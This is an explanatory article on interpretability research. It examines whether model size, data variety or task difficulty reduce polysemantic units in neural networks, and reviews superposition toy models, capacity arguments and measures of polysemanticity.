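# Does scale or data variety reduce polysemanticity in neural networks?

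## Polysemantic units and the three hypotheses

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each of which is a list of numbers. The network computes each number by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applying a simple nonlinear function. The part that computes one number is called a neuron. Networks for images often use convolutional layers, where a channel applies the same set of weights at every position in the image. A single neuron or channel is called a unit, and many researchers start by studying units when they want to know what a network has learned.

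A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Researchers have found polysemantic units in both image classifiers and language models, but they disagree about whether polysemanticity decreases on its own as networks grow and their training data becomes more varied.

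InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, has units of both kinds. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of units in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When they rotated a picture that excited one of these units, its activation gradually fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original. A unit in a later layer, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite this unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shape or other property that cats and cars share.

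In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. They found neurons that are active on French text and almost nothing else. They also found a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to "factors" in "prime factors", to part of "International Coven", and to many other fragments with no visible connection. They caution that one of the French neurons also fires on French names in text that is otherwise not French, and that they cannot rule out a second feature so rare that it never appeared in the sample.

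Interpreting a network means labelling its units and following the connections between them, and polysemantic units make both harder. A strong weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is easy to understand. But if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, as Olah and colleagues point out, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered one at a time. A common shortcut for labelling a unit is to look at the inputs that activate it most, but this can miss its other meanings. When Gurnee and colleagues ran their "prime factors" neuron over 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 16 of the 20 strongest responses were to the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those responses would have mislabelled the neuron as a detector for that fragment.

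The definition is imprecise because what counts as "unrelated" depends on how finely features are divided. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. For that reason, the paper does not treat either term as having a fixed formal definition. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to both left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Nobody would call it polysemantic, though the network detects the two cases separately.

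### Superposition, and polysemantic units without it

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The state of a layer with two neurons is a point on a plane, with one neuron's value along each axis. A feature corresponds to a direction on that plane, and the point moves further in that direction the more strongly the feature is present. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a layer with m neurons has room for m. Superposition means representing more than m features by giving them directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in very small networks and gave the account that most later work starts from.

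Overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Suppose three features share the plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is present, with strength 1, then measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero corrects the two wrong readings, so all three features are recovered exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the layer is at zero, as if none were present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show why overlap works well for features that are seldom present together and badly for features that often are.

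A layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, by simple counting. A layer can also have them when it has no more features than neurons, and the simplest example has two of each.

Call the features "French" and "dog", with strengths f and d. In the tidy arrangement, neuron 1 carries f and neuron 2 carries d. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. The values become:

- neuron 1 = (f − d) / √2
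- neuron 2 = (f + d) / √2

French text with no dog in it gives about 0.71 on both neurons. A dog in English text gives −0.71 on neuron 1 and 0.71 on neuron 2. A dog in French text gives 0 and 1.41. Both neurons now respond to both features, so someone looking at either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. But there are still only as many features as neurons, and the two feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. No information is lost, because adding the two values and dividing by √2 gives f, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives d. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, rather than by what individual neurons respond to.

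Papers disagree about what causes polysemanticity. Gurnee and colleagues call it a consequence of superposition. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a consequence of the freedom to choose coordinates, which is the 45-degree case, and gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that fires on lipstick and on wild boars. That neuron would look the same under either explanation. The difference matters for whether size helps, because extra neurons relieve overcrowding but don't, on their own, realign rotated features with the neurons.

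There is some reason to expect training to align features with neurons, because most layers apply their nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. This means one can't rotate the layer's values and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing what the network computes. The neurons' axes are therefore special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a "privileged basis". Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input of a language model, have no such function applied to them, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to mean anything.

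### Olah's conjecture

The idea that better networks might have cleaner units goes back at least to Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in the late 2010s. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's view in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In his view, very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are hard to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use confused approximations instead. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper and easier to interpret again. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet, an image classifier from two years earlier. He expected interpretability to keep rising until models reached roughly human performance, after which they would move on to concepts that are just as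 crisp but alien to people.

Olah called this summary "pretty accurate" in a comment under Hubinger's post, but later wrote in a comment under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* that the curve came from a talk in about 2017 and was a vague intuition that people shouldn't take too seriously. It was based only on qualitative impressions of vision models. A network with no hidden layer that reads handwritten digits seemed easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer very hard, large convolutional networks for small images perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and then InceptionV1 easier again. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that language models follow the same curve, because language models with a single layer turned out to be fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones.

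The conjecture could also hold while units remain polysemantic. In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan objected that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to find at the level people can inspect. Humans have many clear concepts, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring. A network could likewise have a clear concept of a car and spread it over a dozen neurons that mostly respond to other things. Olah and colleagues describe something close to this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over units that seem mainly to detect dogs.

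### What "stronger" can mean

The horizontal axis of Olah's curve is model strength, which can be measured in several ways. InceptionV1 is more accurate than AlexNet and has many more layers, but it has far fewer parameters (the adjustable weights), so the comparison that inspired the conjecture doesn't show that models with more parameters have cleaner units.

Model size is the number of parameters or units in a network, and width is the number of units in one layer. Adding layers makes a network larger without making it wider. The overcrowding argument depends on width, because the features in a layer must share that layer's units. Parameters and neurons also grow at different rates. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the number of parameters rises about a hundredfold and the number of neurons about 44-fold.

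The amount of data is the number of examples, and its variety is the number of different situations they cover. An agent that replays the same hundred levels of a video game for another month gets more data but no more variety. Task difficulty is how many distinctions a model must draw, and how fine they must be, to do its task well. A classifier trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train both AlexNet and InceptionV1, must tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog. If the same photographs were labelled only "animal" or "not animal", the task would be far easier, but the amount and variety of the images would stay the same.

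Few studies change only one of these quantities at a time, and the word "scale" can make it unclear which one changed. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, for example, uses it for both model size and dataset size. Separating the quantities gives three hypotheses to test, about size, variety and difficulty.

**Size.** Larger models can give features units of their own. Elhage and colleagues hope that a sufficiently large model would dedicate a neuron to each interpretable property that people now see only in polysemantic neurons. Their working definition of a "feature" is a property to which a large enough network will reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It is also unsuitable for testing the size hypothesis, because it makes the hypothesis true by definition, at least in the limit. Olah's conjecture also favours larger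 models. The overcrowding argument assumes that a small network has the right features but too little room for them, whereas Olah conjectures that it doesn't have the right features yet, and that its units are polysemantic because its concepts are confused.

**Variety.** The diversity hypothesis is that varied training data favour general features, and that general features are the ones people can interpret. Hilton and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent that plays a video game with randomly generated levels. They argue that a model trained on only a few situations can memorise them, so training does not favour features that would work elsewhere.

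**Difficulty.** Harder tasks do the same by making shortcuts and memorisation less rewarding. In a comment under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah suggested that networks trained on ImageNet may be easier to interpret because the dataset is harder and they overfit it less, meaning they learn fewer accidental details of the training examples. Olah added a possible link to superposition. A feature that has memorised one peculiar case is almost never active, so it can overlap with other features with little interference, and a network with many such features might pack them tightly.

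The hypotheses about variety and difficulty both face an opposing effect. More situations and finer distinctions usually mean more features worth representing, which crowds a layer of fixed width. A network that must separate a hundred breeds of dog may well learn cleaner features for ears and snouts than one that only has to detect animals, but it also has many more features to fit into the layer.

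## How polysemanticity is measured, and what counts as less of it

Each of the three hypotheses predicts "less polysemanticity", which can mean four things. A network may have more monosemantic units in total, or a larger share of its units may be monosemantic. Its units may be more selective on average, responding strongly to a narrow set of inputs and little to everything else. Or its features may interfere less with one another. These four measures can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows.

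If a layer of 1,000 units has 300 monosemantic units and a layer ten times as wide has 1,500, the number has risen fivefold but the share has fallen from 30% to 15%. The average selectivity score per unit can still rise. If the monosemantic units score 10 in the small layer and 30 in the large one, and all other units score 1, the average rises from 3.7 to about 5.4 because a minority of units have become much more selective.

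Interference depends on the directions of the features. For two features whose directions have length 1, the overlap is the reading along the first direction when only the second feature is present, at strength 1. In the example of three features at 120 degrees, each pair had an overlap of −½. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of all squared overlaps. For d features in a layer of m units, the bound averages d/m − 1 per feature. For three features on a plane this is ½, and the 120-degree arrangement reaches it because each of the other two features contributes ¼. If the small layer represents 3,000 features and the large one 40,000, the bounds per feature are 2 and 3.

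| | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | The larger layer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monosemantic units | 300 | 1,500 | less polysemantic |
| Share of monosemantic units | 30% | 15% | more polysemantic |
| Average selectivity | 3.7 | 5.4 | less polysemantic |
| Lowest possible interference per feature | 2 | 3 | more polysemantic |

Which row matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a detector for French text benefits from a larger number of clean units, since one of them may be the detector. Someone who wants to label every unit and follow the connections needs a high share of clean units, and would have 8,500 unclear ones in the large layer, compared with 700 in the small one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports the pattern in the first two rows, a rising number and a falling share, for neurons that recur across independently trained models.

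The quantity in the fourth row is the hardest to measure. Researchers can read the feature directions off the weights in a toy model, but they have to estimate those directions in a trained network. This quantity also can't replace the other three, because the two features rotated by 45 degrees have no interference and still make both neurons polysemantic. Most studies of trained networks therefore measure the units, using one of several methods.

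### What the common measures capture

The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most and look for a common theme. This ignores inputs that activate the unit only moderately, so the "prime factors" neuron could be mistaken for a detector of German word fragments. The number of examples also affects the result. *Neuron Populations* used a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether a single visual feature explained all the images that most activated a unit in an image model. GPT-5.4 was also given maps of where in each image the unit was active. As the number of images rose from 2 to 50, the proportion of units judged monosemantic fell, and it began to level off at around 20 images.

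A model can judge far more units than people can, but its judgments need checking. The same researchers showed GPT-5.4 a unit's top 20 images and asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate the unit. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because five of the new images were the unit's next strongest and the other five came from the bottom half. The result also shows only that the model has some idea of what a unit responds to. Even with a good idea of that, it could still count one feature as two, or two as one.

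People can also do prediction tasks, as in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. These tasks measure how predictable a unit is, which is not quite the same as how monosemantic it is. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is polysemantic but easy to predict once the examples have shown both, while a unit that responds to one subtle texture may be monosemantic but very hard to predict.

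For language models, researchers often score written descriptions of neurons. One language model reads the texts that activate a neuron and writes the description, and a second, called a simulator, uses it to predict the neuron's activation on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A low score may mean that the neuron has several meanings, but the description could also be poor or the simulator weak. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, point out that a single description tends to be vague and cover several meanings badly. Their system splits the description into separate conditions, groups the similar ones and scores each group.

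Liu and colleagues count between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The three models come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so these counts are not evidence that larger models are more polysemantic. Liu and colleagues also examined only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer they chose. These neurons are unlikely to be typical, and they make up a smaller fraction of a wider layer.

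Sparse probing starts from a feature instead of a neuron. For example, researchers label texts as French or not French and train a linear classifier to tell them apart using at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the network has a good French detector, but that neuron may also detect something else. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), and one unit whose value is the first minus the second. One classifier detects the first feature by checking whether the value is above ½, and another detects the second by checking whether it is below −½. They make mistakes only when both features are present, which hardly ever happens if both are rare. Two single-unit probes can therefore succeed using the same unit. Probes also test only the features that someone thought to label, a limitation that applies to the later comparison of Pythia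 models by sparse probing.

Excess kurtosis can be computed without labels or a judge. It is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3 so that a bell curve scores 0. *Neuron Populations* computes it on a neuron's values across many inputs, taken before the nonlinear function. For language models only, the paper also computes it on the neuron's outgoing weights, to measure whether they point strongly towards a few tokens in the vocabulary or weakly towards many.

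Kurtosis mainly measures how rarely a unit is active. If a unit is at 1 on a fraction p of inputs and at 0 otherwise, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is about 95 if the unit is active on 1% of inputs and about 995 if it is active on 0.1%. A unit that fires on cats for 0.5% of inputs and on cars for another 0.5% also scores 95, the same as a unit that fires only on cats for 1%. A monosemantic unit for a feature present in half of all inputs scores −2, the lowest possible value. If larger models represent rarer features, their average kurtosis will rise even if their units are no more monosemantic. A few extreme units can also raise the average a lot.

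All these measures are substitutes for something researchers could compute directly if they knew the true features, as they do for artificial data. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes networks trained on data with 50 known clusters, and scores each specialised neuron by the share of its activation energy that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that responds only to that cluster scores 1, and one that responds equally to all 50 scores 0.02. Nobody has a list of the true features for trained image and language models, so the best available check is often human judgment. *CBM-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for image classifiers that work through a layer of supposedly nameable concepts. It includes an automatic polysemanticity score that rated every method as highly polysemantic on every dataset and consistently contradicted studies with human users. *CBM-Bench* also proposes a replacement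 and compares both scores with human judgments.

### The Polysemanticity Index, step by step

One can also try to detect several meanings directly by checking whether the inputs that activate a unit most fall into separate groups. *DUNE* (2026) uses a simple version adapted from earlier work. It takes a unit's top 30 inputs, converts each into a list of numbers with an image encoder, divides them into two groups, and measures the distance between the groups' centres. This method always produces two groups, even from 30 pictures of the same thing, so a score like this is useful mainly for ranking units.

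Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, ask for more evidence before they call a channel of an image classifier polysemantic. They use CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to points in a shared space, where matching images and texts lie close together.

1. Find the 50 image patches that activate the channel most, and convert each into a point with CLIP.
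2. Divide the points into two, three, four and five groups. For each point, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, and compute (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 this is 0.6. The average over all points, for whichever number of groups does best, is the first score, S.
3. Compare the groups with the class labels of the images. The second score, Q, is 0 if groups and labels are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.
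4. For the centre of each group, find the two closest of 1,602 short texts, and subtract the similarity of the second from that of the first. A large gap means that one description fits the group clearly better than any other. The average gap is the third score, D.
5. Compute each score again on 20 randomised versions of the data. Express the real score as a number of standard deviations above the random average, and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, so that 0.5 means no better than chance.
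6. Multiply the three results.

A channel at chance on all three scores gets an index of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A channel that is two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.68. If one of those scores is at chance instead, the index drops to about 0.39. So a high index requires groups that are separate, match the labels and have clear names.

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to ResNet-50. The top patches of channel 1680 split 54% to 46% between column-like vertical structures and foliage, and the channel correctly gets a high index. Channel 1721 responds consistently to dog faces. Its patches form small groups by pose, but the groups don't have distinct names, so the index is correctly lower.

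A low index doesn't prove that a unit has a single meaning, though. The many unrelated triggers of a unit like the "prime factors" neuron might not form two to five neat groups, and the unit would then score low despite being extremely polysemantic. The requirement for labels and names also affects some layers more than others. Gupta and Kumar find that the later of the two stages they tested is more polysemantic, with a median above the 75th percentile of the earlier stage. But units in later layers respond more to objects and their parts, which have names and match class labels, while units in earlier layers respond more to textures, which often don't. This could explain at least some of the difference.

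A more basic problem is that the calibration of S, as described, can't separate real groups from chance. The randomised versions are supposed to have no groups, but Gupta and Kumar produce them by rotating all the points together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the groups are still there and S should come out the same.

They also tested ten channels with a high index by replacing the patch that activated each channel most. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 relative to the channel's typical range, and a patch from the channel's other group lowered it significantly. They take this as confirmation that the groups are real. The results do suggest that the channel distinguishes the groups, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea of a unit with two meanings, since patches from the other group are also among the 50 that activate it most. Perhaps those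 patches activate the channel strongly only in their original surroundings.

The ranking of channels is not very stable either. The ranking from 40 patches correlates with the original ranking from 50 at only 0.42, and the ranking from 10 patches correlates with it at 0.21. When CLIP's text encoder is replaced with another one, the new D scores correlate with the original ones at 0.21. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that scores which rely on an outside encoder are hard to compare across models. For example, if the larger of two models groups images more as CLIP does, its units will form tidier groups in CLIP's space even if they are more polysemantic.

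### Coherent top examples can mislead

A clear theme in a unit's top examples can mislead people about what the unit represents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, can appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. They found the same for linear combinations of neurons, which are directions that need not line up with any single neuron.

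They trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's sentence representations. If a model places similar sentences near each other, the sentences furthest along almost any direction, even a random one, will tend to be similar. They will have something in common whether or not the direction represents a feature. Coherent top examples alone are therefore little evidence that a neuron is special.

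A larger model may well group similar inputs more tightly. The inputs at the extremes of every direction, including every neuron, would then be more coherent, even if no feature had moved closer to having its own neuron. Suppose annotators find patterns for 65% of neurons in a small model and 82% in a large one, while the figures for random directions are 60% and 80%. More neurons have patterns in the large model, but their advantage over random directions has shrunk from 5 points to 2. Distinguishing tighter grouping from a drop in polysemanticity therefore requires testing random directions in both models.

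The choice of text is another source of error. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute the illusion to common datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences. A neuron with several meanings may show only one of them in a given dataset. If a larger model's neurons respond to rarer things, the same dataset will miss more of their meanings, and they will seem less polysemantic than they are.

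The same concern applies to automatic scores. Shi and colleagues tested this on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split another network's activations into many rarely active components. They scored how well written explanations predicted each component's activity. The score was 0.87 when part of the autoencoder was frozen at its random starting values or kept close to them, and 0.90 after full training. These components are not neurons, and the rest of the autoencoder was still trained, but the result shows that a high explanation score can come from directions that changed very little in training.

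### Neurons that respond to a word

If a neuron fires on a sentence about a lender and on one about a riverside, and both contain the word "bank", it may be detecting the word rather than combining two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings and compared activations at the word in question for four kinds of sentence pair: the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings, different words with the same meaning, and different words with different meanings.

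In all nine language models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. When they applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. They had chosen the sentences for their ambiguous words, so this figure isn't the error rate in ordinary text. Their correction for shared words removes the polysemantic label from only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons flagged in GPT-2, but it adjusts for just the strongest word detectors, and they regard it as a lower bound.

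This effect varies in strength, which affects comparisons between models. Ait Hou and Hwa subtract the similarity of pairs that share only a meaning from that of pairs that share only a word, then divide by the difference between the two extreme conditions. The resulting ratio is 0 if word and meaning matter equally and 1 if the word accounts for everything. In the first layer, it is 0.84 for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 0.91 for those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion. Most of that rise is already present in the word embeddings. The ratio then falls with depth, reaching 0.29 in the last layer of both GPT-2 and the largest Pythia model. Comparing first layers could therefore make the larger Pythia models look more polysemantic only because their neurons depend more on the word. Comparing a small model's early layers with a large model's late ones would wrongly make the large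 model look less polysemantic. It is unclear how many neurons would be misclassified, since the ratio describes whole layers and not individual neurons.

### How finely to divide concepts

Every measure depends on a choice about how broad a single feature can be. The unit for cats and dogs discussed earlier has one feature if we count mammals and two if we count species. *Neuron Populations* set a generous standard by instructing GPT-5.4 to count a shared texture or an abstract concept as one feature, even if it has no easy name. *NeuronScope* is stricter. It assigns three meanings to a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B: the name "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), the names of towns known for particular institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. Each meaning includes the one before, so one could equally say that the neuron detects the names of towns.

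Better models presumably draw finer distinctions, so whether a measure shows an effect of size can depend on how broadly it defines a concept. For example, a small model might have one unit for mammals, while a large model has separate units for cats, dogs and horses. If "mammal" counts as a single concept, all four units are monosemantic and size makes no difference, but if each species is a separate concept, only the large model's three units are monosemantic. A large model may also have units for abstract concepts, and a judge that doesn't recognise these as single concepts will call the units polysemantic, making the model look more polysemantic than it is.

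This problem remains even when the same judge scores both models with the same instructions, because one standard can suit one model's features better than the other's. Scoring the same units at two or more levels would show how much of a trend depends on the choice of level.

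## Does a wider network share its neurons less?

The size hypothesis rests mostly on an argument about capacity, which has three premises:

1. Units respond to several features because a layer has more features to represent than units.
2. Widening a layer adds units faster than it adds features.
3. Training uses the added units to separate features that used to share.

Suppose a layer of 1,000 units represents 3,000 features. If it grows to 3,000 units and still represents the same 3,000 features, each feature can have its own unit. But if the wider layer represents 9,000 features, there are still three times as many features as units. And if training spreads each feature over many units, the units stay polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

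### When two features share a dimension

Elhage and colleagues tested the first premise in a network so simple that they could choose the features themselves. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (0) with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

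h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a table of weights, and b is a list of constants. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance. Importance reflects how much a feature matters to the task. A detector for floppy ears, for example, is very useful to a classifier that must tell dog breeds apart.

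A network can give a feature its own dimension, make it share one, or leave it out. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the outcome depends on how often each feature is absent. When all the features are always present, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and leaves out the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

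The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why rare features share dimensions. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or give one the direction +1 and the other −1. With opposite directions, ReLU sets the negative reading to zero when only one feature is present, as it did for the three features on a plane. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. Suppose each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Dropping one causes an error on 5% of inputs, while sharing causes an error on only 0.25%. If both features are always present, sharing causes an error every time.

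Importance matters too, because a collision damages both features. If one feature is far more important than the other, the network can do better by representing only that one. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first and trained ten models for each combination of importance and sparsity. The models switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the second feature the whole dimension. Without the ReLU, sharing never helps, because the network can't correct the negative readings.

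Nothing in this network makes the axes of h special, so these experiments are about dimensions rather than neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version that has neurons because it applies ReLU to h. With ten features and five neurons, all the neurons were monosemantic when features were present on at least half of inputs. Only one was monosemantic when features were present on 12% of inputs, and none were at 8%. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so they show what the optimal solution looks like more than what a typical run produces.

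A third network had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. All the neurons were monosemantic when each feature was present in 30% of inputs, and all were highly polysemantic when each was present in 0.1%. At frequencies in between, the network had both kinds, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

The toy models therefore show that overcrowding can produce polysemantic neurons if the features are rare enough. The evidence that it does so in large networks is less direct. Elhage and colleagues point out that InceptionV1 has a larger fraction of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. This fits their account, but the layers also differ in many other ways. Networks can also develop polysemantic neurons when they have more than enough units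 for their features, and widening can't reduce that polysemanticity by relieving overcrowding.

### How a layer divides its capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned "sharing a dimension" into a number. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the capacity of that feature is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one that overlaps with others has less. A feature that the layer ignores has a capacity of 0. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its width.

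In the pentagon, each direction has length 1 and neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature's squared overlaps are 1 with itself, about 0.095 with each of its two neighbours, and about 0.655 with each of the other two. These add up to 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 2/5. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total is also 2 in the other two arrangements. Two opposite pairs give four features 1/2 each and the fifth nothing, while two dedicated dimensions give two features 1 each and the other three nothing. With a third dimension, five features sharing equally would have 3/5 each, and with five dimensions each feature could have its own.

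Training should give capacity to whichever feature reduces the loss most for each addition. It makes sense to spread capacity over many features if each addition to a feature helps less than the one before, but if each helps more, it makes sense to complete one feature before starting another, and features don't share neurons.

Scherlis and colleagues studied a toy network that has to add up the squares of its inputs, each multiplied by its importance, and worked out that which case applies depends on the kurtosis of the features. Kurtosis here is the excess kurtosis described earlier without subtracting 3, calculated from a feature's values instead of a unit's activations. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, every feature has either a full dimension or none, so a layer of width m keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions.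 If a feature is present with probability p, and its values when present are uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when the feature is present on less than 60% of inputs.

The exact threshold is specific to this toy network. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern with other nonlinear functions, but with different boundaries. In Elhage and colleagues' network, which had six features and three dimensions, a feature could continue sharing even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

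In their formula, when the kurtosis k is above 3, features more important than a cut-off λ get a full dimension, those less important than 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share. Widening the layer lowers λ. The effect on sharing depends on how quickly importance falls from the most important feature to the least.

Take k = 19, which corresponds to features present on slightly under 10% of inputs. A feature can then be nine times less important than the cut-off and still get some capacity. Suppose that there is practically no limit to the number of features. In one case, importance falls with the square of a feature's rank, so the tenth feature is 100 times less important than the first. In the other, it falls exponentially, by 63% with every 1,000 ranks. The formula gives these results:

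| How importance falls | Width | Features with their own dimension | Features that share | Dimensions they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of rank | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| With the square of rank | 15,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Exponentially | 1,500 | 775 | 2,200 | 725 |
| Exponentially | 15,000 | 14,275 | 2,200 | 725 |

In the first case, a layer ten times as wide has ten times as many features with their own dimension and ten times as many that share one, so a third of the dimensions are shared at either width. In the second case, the number of features that share stays the same, so they take up 48% of the narrow layer but 5% of the wide one. The capacity argument therefore fails if there is always a long tail of slightly less important features, and works if the less important features soon become negligible.

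Widening a layer also reduces sharing once the layer represents every feature. If the first case had only 30,000 features in total, a layer of width 15,000 would represent all of them, and further widening could only separate them. At a width of 30,000, each feature could have its own dimension.

Features share dimensions more when they are rarer. If each feature is present on one input in a million, the kurtosis is 1.8 million. If importance also falls as the square of rank, half of the layer's dimensions hold shared features at any width, and each of those dimensions holds about 950 features on average.

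Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, stay at a constant fraction of features, or grow, and asked how the answer depends on the importance curve. In this calculation, superposition fades with the exponential curve and stays at a constant fraction with the square curve. Nobody knows the importance curve of a real network. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* assumes one that falls as a power of rank, like the square curve, in its model of which features become isolated in single neurons.

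Even a capacity of 1 doesn't guarantee a monosemantic neuron. For example, the two features rotated by 45 degrees each have a capacity of 1. The way features share also matters. If they form small, separate groups, as they often do in the network of Elhage and colleagues, each neuron could mix only a few features. In the network of Scherlis and colleagues, all the sharing features form one large group, and its neurons mix many features.

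### What the extra width holds

The second premise says that the number of units grows faster than the number of features. Elhage and colleagues found an exception in a version of their first network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. When they doubled the number of dimensions, the network learned twice as many features, so the average number of features per dimension stayed the same. This happens as long as the data contain many more features than the layer has dimensions.

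*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same kind of network when the number of features is limited. The network represents only some of the features below a critical width and all of them above it. The loss depends only weakly on width below this point, but falls in inverse proportion to width above it. So the effect of widening a real network depends on whether it is still below its critical width, with features left to add.

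Language seems to have plenty of features left for a model to add. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. A model could always add a feature for one more minor author, village or software library.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain more precisely why larger models reach further into this tail. They analyse a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks, each needing several features. A feature's usefulness is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N most useful features.

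For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that the features of each task contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives the first five features of the common task a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the best feature of the rare task 0.05. A network of width four therefore uses all its dimensions for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A network of width five uses its fifth dimension for the rare task.

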